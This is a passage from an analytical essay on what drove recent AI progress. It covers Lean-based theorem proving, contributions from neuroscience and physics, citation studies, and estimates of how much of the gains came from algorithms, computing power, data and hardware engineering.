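AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had ever written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did less harm than one might expect, because they were usually still precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. When a problem was hard, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained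 on them before trying the original again, as a mathematician might start with special cases.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students (Google DeepMind, 2024). They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the fourth using its own formal language rather than Lean. The two unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

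The comparison with human medallists favours the AI system. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. Contestants get nine hours, but the system needed several days of computation, according to the team quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

### Gold medals without Lean

In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and human graders marked the work. Neither company has described its training fully enough to rule out some use of formal proofs, but neither model needed the proof assistant Lean to find or check its answers during the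 contest.

Other systems did well with Lean that year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, as another gold-medal-level system. On the 2025 Putnam competition's 12 problems, set for North American undergraduates, one Lean-based system solved 11 and two others solved all 12. But Aristotle also works out arguments informally before writing them in Lean, so part of its ability comes from the same kind of language modelling the other two gold-medal systems used.

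Even AlphaProof's training did not depend on type theory specifically, because any strict proof checker could supply the reward. In 2020 OpenAI trained a language model to find proofs in Metamath, whose main library rests on set theory. Lean's advantage was that many mathematicians liked using it and had built a large library of definitions and theorems that a learning system could draw on.

The type theory in Lean was also old, descending from a system that Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet developed in the 1980s. The most exciting work in type theory in 2013 was homotopy type theory, which treats types as if they were shapes. Its main textbook came out in the same month as the LessWrong thread, but the current version of Lean does not use it. A forecaster who had followed type theory closely at the time would have learned very little about when a machine would do well at the olympiad.

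Lean matters more in research, where there are no known answers to check against. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to resolve Problem 728 on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument in ordinary language and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, which Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote to make it easier for people to read. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* credits Aristotle and a rival system, AxiomProver, with formal solutions to open Erdős problems. It also describes a project in which one mathematician guided an AI system through the formal proof of a result in mathematical physics in ten days.

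*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says the kernel completely eliminates hallucinations, but the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In November 2025 Aristotle proved Problem 124 as the Erdős website stated it. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the wording had made the problem easier, and that a harder version was still open.

Type theory therefore helped produce AlphaProof's ability, but in the general-purpose models it has mostly served to check results. That could change, because developers can train new models on proofs that Lean has accepted. If AI systems write more mathematics than people have time to referee, a shortage of reliable checking may also limit how fast mathematics advances.

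### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Neuroscience contributed to the design of neural networks. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while cells they called complex responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a program with alternating layers of units modelled on these two types of cell. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs later built a network with a similar structure and trained it to read handwritten postcodes.

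Such a network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture. A 3 × 3 grid has nine weights, whereas a layer that connected every pixel of a 100 × 100 picture to each of 10,000 units would have 100 million. With fewer weights, the network can learn from fewer examples, and it can recognise a pattern anywhere in the picture once it has learned to recognise it in one corner. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition was convolutional, so research on cats contributed to one of the most important results in machine learning.

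But developers took the wiring from the brain and the learning method from elsewhere. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong essay that likens convolutional networks to the cortex, acknowledges that there is little consensus on how a brain could do anything equivalent to backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradient. The essay also describes HMAX, a vision program from the late 1990s that used edge detectors copied from biology and did only a little learning. HMAX was closer to the biology in that respect, but the networks that learned their own features performed better.

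Neuroscience may also have encouraged people to look for general learning methods. In a 2000 experiment, researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed edge-detecting cells, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. The essay suggests that a popular account of the experiment helped prepare the way for deep learning by making it plausible that one algorithm could learn many tasks. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the cortex in a 2013 conversation with Amodei. Such encouragement can matter a great deal, but nobody knows how to measure its effect.

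The visual cortex has less influence on today's designs. Many leading models cut a picture into patches and process them with a transformer, which has to learn most of what a convolutional network has built in.

### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Reinforcement learning has a longer relationship with the study of the brain, and much of the influence went the other way. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise, meaning the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into an algorithm for computers in the 1980s. The program keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come in each situation, and updates it with the prediction error

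δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received. (The full formula also makes distant rewards count for less.)

Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows. At first every V is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions, V is 1 when the light is on. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the light, which comes on without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

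Wolfram Schultz had found the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired when juice came as a surprise, later fired at the signal that predicted it, and fell below their normal activity when the juice failed to arrive. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used the algorithm to explain these recordings. In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved game-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later, DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported that mice seem to do something similar, with different dopamine cells reflecting higher or lower predictions of reward.

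The computer scientists had their algorithm before they knew about the dopamine cells, so neuroscience mainly gave them evidence that their approach was promising. Psychology deserves more of the credit for the original idea. Some, but not all, methods for training language models with reinforcement learning still learn an estimate like V.

In 2017 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and co-founder of DeepMind, argued with three colleagues in the journal *Neuron* that brain research can both inspire new algorithms and support existing ones. Their examples included convolutional networks, reinforcement learning, attention and several kinds of memory. This was a fair summary of the previous decades, but it was a poor guide to the next few years. The transformer had appeared only a month earlier, and its form of attention came from a fix for a problem in machine translation. Residual connections,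 Adam and pretraining on web text also owe little to the brain. A transformer can compare every word in a long passage with thousands of others, which is quite unlike how people remember what they read.

Hassabis and his colleagues also described a method, inspired by how brains seem to protect old memories, that slows changes to the parameters most important for earlier tasks. Developers rarely use it on large language models, although those models forget when they learn something new. If general intelligence requires learning continually from experience, neuroscience may still contribute something important.

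Some of the AI work in neuroscience has also moved away from biology. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) found AI terms in the titles or abstracts of 26,374 out of 855,691 neuroscience papers, about 3 per cent. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that such papers drew heavily on computer science, physics and statistics, and that core neuroscience subjects influenced them less over time.

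### Magnets, memories and noise

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the mathematics of magnets to design a network that stores memories. Each atom in a simple model of a magnet points up or down and influences the others, and the atoms tend to settle into an arrangement with low energy. Hopfield's units have values s of +1 or −1, and the energy of the network is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum counts each pair of units once and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. To store a pattern, the network sets each weight to the product of the two units' values. For the pattern (+1, +1, −1), the weights are w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1, and the energy is −3. If an error changes the second unit to −1, the energy rises to +1. The network then changes any unit whose reversal would lower the energy. Here only the second unit qualifies, so the network recovers the stored pattern.

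In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added chance to this design and called the result a Boltzmann machine, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. The machine visits each arrangement with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T acts as the temperature, and it can learn which arrangements should be likely. In 2006 Hinton used a simplified version to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived interest in them. Within a few years researchers found they could train deep networks without this step, and most stopped using it. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

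Attention weights have the same form as Boltzmann's formula, with each relevance score in place of −E and a temperature of 1. Language models also use the formula to choose the next token, and developers can adjust the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the model chooses the most probable token more often.

In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and his colleagues showed that attention performs the same calculation as one step of a modernised Hopfield network. This connection does not count as a contribution from physics, because the inventors of the transformer had arrived at attention in a different way three years earlier.

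Diffusion models have a much more direct debt to physics. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues borrowed an idea from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, which studies systems that are still changing, such as ink spreading through water. Their program takes a training picture x and repeatedly mixes in a little random noise z:

x ← √(1 − β) x + √β z.

With β = 0.01, a thousand steps leave less than 1 per cent of the original signal. The network learns to undo these steps one at a time, so that it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Because each step is small, its reverse is also close to a bell curve, and the network only has to learn where the curve should lie. Reversing the whole process at once would be extremely hard.

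The pictures from 2015 were crude. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training and produced much better ones, and diffusion soon became the leading method for generating images. Most leading language models still generate text one token at a time, so this contribution has mattered more for pictures and video than for the general-purpose models people usually have in mind when they ask about AGI.

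### Which fields AI papers cite

Histories of individual fields can mislead, because a writer can choose the fields that supply good examples. Several teams have instead counted references across many papers. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, used a database of papers going back to 1950 and found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while recent ones cited mathematics and computer science most strongly. A summary on a co-author's website, *evolution of AI*, mentions a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science.

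Research on natural language processing has become especially inward-looking. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined about 77,000 papers in the field and their 3.1 million references, using a program to assign the cited papers to 23 fields. Computer science, which includes machine learning, received 81.8 per cent of the citations, linguistics 7.6 per cent, mathematics 2.8 and psychology 2.6. Computer science's share rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020, and citations from language papers to other language papers rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2020.

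*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found a similar concentration in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Eight of the ten fields they cited most were in computer science. In papers with industry funding, 77 per cent of citations went to the top ten fields, compared with 72 per cent in papers with no declared funding.

These figures are evidence against the parity claim, because AI researchers might be expected to cite a dozen outside fields more if those fields mattered as much as machine learning. However, the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the figures depend heavily on how a study classifies papers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers and attributed 30 per cent of machine learning's citations to statistical disciplines, including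 statistical physics. This is doubtful support for physics, because the same classification connects most citations in one part of web-search research to computational mechanics, which normally deals with forces and flows.

Field labels also hide borrowing within AI. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Li et al., 2026) sorted 573,126 citations and found that researchers in language, vision and machine learning each cited their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Language research appeared relatively isolated from the other two, even though the transformer, which came out of work on translation, had by then spread through both. The 2017 transformer paper was counted as machine learning because it appeared at a machine-learning conference, so later citations of it were not counted as citations of language research.

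More fundamentally, citations record what researchers choose to acknowledge. Researchers rarely cite Boltzmann when they use his formula, or Hubel and Wiesel when they use a convolutional network, because everyone in the field already knows these things. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the average cited paper was only about five years old, and that papers two years old were cited most often. A field that supplied an essential idea in 1960 will hardly appear in such data. People also carry ideas between fields without citing their sources. Hinton, for example, studied experimental psychology before he worked on neural networks.

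Citations can exaggerate a field's importance too. A paper may cite neuroscience in its first paragraph and use nothing from it afterwards, yet that citation counts as much as one for the paper's central method. Companies now publish some of their most important models in reports outside the conferences that these studies cover. Chip designers and systems engineers seldom appear in reference lists, however much they contribute.

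A more useful measure of a field's contribution is how much longer today's models would have taken to build without it. We can't observe that delay, but some of the borrowed ideas could have come from elsewhere. In the 1970s, economists were using the formula behind attention weights to predict how people would choose between cars and buses. In the late 1980s, speech researchers reused the same weights at different moments in a recording, much as a convolutional network reuses them across an image. Without Lean, researchers could have used Metamath to check a learning system's proofs. It is harder to find another source for diffusion, because physics shaped the whole method, but other methods for generating images already existed. These alternatives suggest that losing any one of the three fields would have delayed today's language models less than losing the research on training large networks,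 so it is hard to argue that any of the three contributed as much to current systems as that research did.

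## How much of the measured gain came from computing power, algorithms and data

The contribution of research on training large networks is better documented than that of neuroscience or physics, because developers often publish how much computing power a model used and how well it performed. Researchers use these figures to estimate how much of the improvement came from computing power, how much from algorithms and how much from data. This breakdown matters to forecasters. If models improve mainly because companies buy more chips, a new method that raises a benchmark score is weaker evidence that AGI is approaching, and progress may slow when spending slows.

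These studies define algorithmic progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Measuring it requires knowing what more computing power would have achieved with the same methods.

### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used in training. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which DeepMind researchers fitted it to hundreds of training runs and used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

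L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text increases. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because each token requires roughly two per parameter to make a prediction and four to compute the gradient.

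For one collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and α = β ≈ 0.353. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should therefore have a loss of about 1.87 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 2.57. Ten times the computing power would allow about 3.2 times as many of both parameters and tokens. The last two terms would each fall to about 0.23, which would lower the loss to about 2.33.

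Suppose that a year later another team reaches 2.57 with only 0.71 billion parameters and 14.1 billion tokens. Training the first model took 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, and training the second took half as many, so efficiency doubled in a year.

Real models rarely have exactly equal losses, so researchers add time to the formula. *Algorithmic progress in language models* replaces N and D with effective quantities that grow each year:

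N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and the data determine the rates a and b. If effective size doubles every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective computing power doubles every T_C months, where 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. In the example, effective size and effective data both double every 24 months, so effective computing power doubles every 12 months.

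The Chinchilla formula was itself an advance of this kind. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to spend most of a larger budget on a larger network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes their mistake to measurements taken early in training. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla formula recommends about 20. By following the formula, developers of the largest models could reach a given loss with a half to a quarter of the computing power, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

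The formula becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated from the models used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened. This is a reason for caution about any estimate that depends on a long extrapolation.

### Halving times for images and text

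In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied a similar model to networks tested on ImageNet since 2012. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months.

An earlier study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used a single target, the performance of the 2012 competition winner, and found that the computing power needed to match it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that such a result depends heavily on the target. In their data, the halving time was 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 per cent and less than one month for 88 per cent. Algorithms seem to explain more of the gain as the target gets harder, and can seem to explain nearly all of it. This is because an old method soon reaches an easy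 target when given more computing power, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. That rate implies that models became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023, though no comparison in the data showed a gain anywhere near that large. The computing power developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period.

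The method also assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given time. But laboratories with better methods may also train larger models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of methods from the effect of size. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

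### Why the shares depend on the order

A halving time describes how fast algorithms improved, but it doesn't give their share of the total improvement. That share may have no single value, because a better design can produce a larger gain when developers use more computing power.

Suppose a model scores 10 on a test. A new architecture alone would raise the score to 14, more computing power alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 60, a total gain of 50 points.

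| Order of addition | Credit to architecture | Credit to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | 4 points (8%) | 46 points (92%) |
| Computing power first | 30 points (60%) | 20 points (40%) |
| Average of the two | 17 points (34%) | 33 points (66%) |

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide what they earn together. Separately, the two changes would have added 4 + 20 = 24 points. The other 26 points appear only when both changes are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the scores don't show that it is correct.

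Taking logarithms doesn't remove the ambiguity here, because the architecture multiplies the score by 1.4 without the extra computing power and by 2 with it. Logarithms would work if each change always multiplied the score by the same factor. The architecture's 34 per cent share also can't be used to predict the effect of removing it, since the score would then fall from 60 to 30, a loss of three-fifths of the gain.

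Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each input's contribution over the six possible orders of adding algorithms, computing power and data. Algorithms accounted for 71 per cent of the gain between the 2012 winner and the network ResNeXt-101, but only 25 per cent between ResNeXt-101 and a later network, BiT-L. Across all their comparisons, algorithms and computing power contributed about equally.

Algorithms accounted for between 5 and 40 per cent of the improvement in language models' predictions, measured by Shapley shares, and scale accounted for the rest. For example, larger networks and more text accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement between a network from 2012 and GPT-3, and 93 per cent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Comparing the logarithms of the same paper's two growth factors, 22,000 for algorithms and one million for scale, gives algorithms a share of 42 per cent.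 This figure describes growth in resources, whereas the Shapley shares describe improvement in predictions, so the two needn't agree.

### Two changes that matter more at scale

If new algorithms made models 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to identify them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older ones. Most of the replacements made little difference. Going back from SwiGLU to an older formula increased the computing power the model needed by 17 per cent, and changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

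All the tested changes together made the transformer about 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older kind of language model. That is well under half the figure the team got by multiplying the gains from separate tests. Separate tests can exaggerate what each replacement contributed, because an old component may do worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. Even when the team included other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and mixtures of experts, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

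Most of the missing gain appeared only when the team varied the scale. The transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as training got longer and networks got larger. According to figures quoted by Epoch AI, the modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of leading models in 2023. They estimated gains of 352 times from the transformer, 3.7 times from Chinchilla's division of the computing budget and 2.6 times from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gain.

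These numbers are uncertain. The team trained its LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the comparison at 2023 scale requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930 for the same period, roughly twice the figure in the main text. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the finding that the transformer gains more from scale doesn't depend on the exact total.

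A rate of algorithmic progress can also be misleading. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and invents nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two. The measured rate of progress is therefore 63 per cent a year or zero, depending on which older model is the baseline.

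*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and equipment. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is whatever T doesn't explain. When a better algorithm works only with more computing power, this model credits A with gains that also required a larger T. In an extreme case that the paper considers, better algorithms stop raising capability until developers have enough computing power to exploit them.

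Inventions of this kind are also hard to recognise early. In a small experiment, a change that will matter greatly at scale may look no better than other changes, or even worse. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in the same time. This helps explain why the transformer's early scores in machine translation gave so little indication of what followed.

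### Estimates from late 2025 and early 2026

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow task, and people care more about what models can do. But most benchmarks last only a year or two before leading models approach the maximum score, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumed that

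score of m on b = σ(s(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and s measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If C is 2, D is 1.5 and s is 2, the model scores 73 per cent. Models that never took the same test can then appear on one scale, provided that other models link their tests. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which is only roughly true.

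The team then related capability to F, the number of operations in training:

C = k ln F + q,

where k measures how much more computing power helps and q measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used Meta's Llama models, which come in families that share a training method but differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because k appears in an exponent, small changes in it matter a great deal. The first two Llama families implied factors of 5 and 4, and the third implied 20. Allowing for uncertainty, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50.

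The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. Better algorithms and data would therefore account for slightly more than half of the gain, and more computing power for the rest. The order in which these contributions are added doesn't affect the split, but only because the model assumes that k is constant. That assumption is wrong if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the transformer.

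Aaron Scher of MIRI made an even higher estimate in December 2025. According to Epoch AI, he measured how fast the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell over time. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and his overall guess was 20, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. This method needs fewer assumptions about scaling, but it often has only a handful of models to compare, which can produce implausible rates. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

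Ho's review for Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Ho tries to include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which most of the studies leave out, though developers publish very little about how much computing power these stages use. The table converts all the estimates to the same form.

| Source | Performance measured | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Range |
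|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, at the scale of leading models | 2.1 times | Much lower at small scale |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, as quoted by Epoch AI | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
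| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The three estimates from 2025 and 2026 that go beyond text prediction are much higher than the others. This may mean that progress has sped up. It may also mean that benchmark scores respond to something that text prediction misses, most likely data.

### Better data

If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are transformers, and Ho doubts that changes in design could account for a gain that large. He thinks better data explain a large part of the difference between the models, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the gain.

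Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains most of the gains credited to algorithms. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of mathematics, code and questions written by other models. AI companies now also pay specialists to write problems and worked solutions.

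Millidge suggested testing his claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection came from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

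With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han considered the two gains mostly independent, because adding them explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains don't multiply when measured in computing power. Patel and Han put the combined gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, far below the 44 times that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. The separate gains overstate the combined one, as they do for the components of a transformer.

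The experiment also can't show what happens at the scale of leading models. Large networks may have less need for careful filtering, because they can learn from both good and poor text, and because filtering leaves less text to train on. Patel and Han tested their models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, and a programming test would have favoured different data. They left out text written by other models, which has become a large part of training data.

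Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the accounting. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of the computing power. But the 3 per cent doesn't include the computing power used to train BERT. Distillation can therefore make progress look very fast when part of the saving comes from computation already done for the larger model.

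Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the 22,000-fold gain with changes to the model and its computing budget, but one of them said in the discussion under Millidge's essay that this doesn't mean data contributed little. Their estimate measures loss on a fixed kind of text, and better data may improve a model's answers without much effect on that loss. Ho also argues that data mattered, because capabilities improved in 2025 although the computing power used for training hardly grew, and changes that depend on larger scale can't easily explain that improvement.

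Gains from data are harder for a forecaster to interpret than gains from a general method. If a company writes a million practice problems in accounting, its model will improve at accounting, and perhaps at little else. Like Patel, Millidge takes the need for so much tailored practice as evidence that AGI is further away. A commenter on the essay points out that models already improve at some things nobody trained them on, such as the video game *Pokémon*. The commenter adds that a company could automate most jobs by repeating the process for one skill after another. Such automation might transform the economy without producing AGI.

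### Chips and systems engineering

Most of these studies attribute the largest or second-largest share of the gain to computing power, which they treat as something developers can simply buy. That computing power depends on decades of work by chip designers and by systems engineers, who write the software that makes many processors work together.

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition shows how much progress depended on graphics processors. Its main ingredients, convolution and gradient descent, were decades old. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, trained it in less than a week on two graphics processors made for video games. Neither had enough memory for the whole network, so he divided it between them. Graphics processors perform many simple calculations at once, which makes them good at the matrix multiplication that training requires. In 2007 Nvidia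 had released tools that made it much easier to program its processors for other purposes, and without those tools the same network would have taken far longer to train.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. On her account, ordinary processors held neural networks back for decades because they worked mostly one step at a time, and the networks succeeded once graphics processors became easy to use. She worried that chips designed for today's networks would make it even harder to test a different approach.

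Erdil and Besiroglu cite a result that fits her argument. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, reproduced a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. When he gave a tiny image transformer the same amount of computing power, it performed badly, so someone who had invented it in 1989 might well have abandoned it.

Hooker's claim is hard to test in general, because we can't observe how well the losing ideas would have done on hardware made for them. The transformer's inventors also deliberately chose a design that suited such chips, so luck is only part of the explanation. But her argument matters for anyone who uses benchmarks as a proxy, because a good idea may score poorly if suitable hardware doesn't exist yet.

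FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows a contribution that most of the estimates omit. Because a transformer scores every token against every other, a passage of 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million scores for each set of attention weights. A graphics processor has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a large, slower one farther away. Moving the table between the two took longer than the arithmetic.

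FlashAttention works through the passage in blocks small enough for the fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. To find the weights for scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, it can add exp(2) + exp(1) ≈ 10.1 from the first block, add exp(0) = 1 from the second, and divide by 11.1 at the end. The output is the same as before, apart from rounding, but the model trains considerably faster and can handle much longer passages.

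FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations a model requires, so a study that counts operations records no progress from it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this omission and mention others, such as methods for dividing a model among many processors. Patel and Han argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of computing power usable. A big training run can fail because gradients grow out of control or the processors run out of memory. When engineers solve such a problem, the next model uses more computing power, and the gain is attributed to computing power.

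Moore's law would provide only about 32 times more computing power per dollar in a decade, so it can't explain the millionfold increase by itself. Companies also spent far more money, trained for longer and bought chips with special circuits for multiplying matrices. None of the studies separates the contribution of engineering from that of larger budgets. A complete comparison of the dozen fields would need to know engineering's share, because chips and systems engineering may be the strongest rival to machine learning among them.

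### From inputs to fields, and from old abilities to new ones

The parity claim compares fields, whereas these studies divide gains among inputs. The categories also overlap. "Algorithms" can include both Adam, which grew partly out of optimisation theory, and attention, which came from research on translation. "Data" includes filters that are themselves neural networks.

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to dividing the gain among research fields, because they traced it to particular inventions. The move from LSTMs to transformers, which came from machine-learning research, accounted for 72 per cent of the total gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale. This result favours machine learning over the other fields, but it counts only what the transformer added to an earlier neural network. It leaves out matrix algebra, gradient descent and everything else the two designs share.

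Another problem is that most of the estimates measure how much less computing power it takes to do something that models could already do. This is clearest for loss on Wikipedia text, which even the weakest models in the sample could predict to some extent. For a new ability, the reduction may be impossible to calculate. Gundlach and colleagues note that if an old method stops improving before it reaches the required level, no amount of computing power would get it there, so the gain can't be expressed as a finite factor.

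Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, come near this limit. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that they improved results on some benchmarks as much as the transformer did, and Ho's review estimates that their gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using roughly 10 times the training compute. This estimate is possible because earlier models could answer some of the questions. The gain from training a model to follow instructions is harder to express as an amount of compute, because this training makes the model far more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

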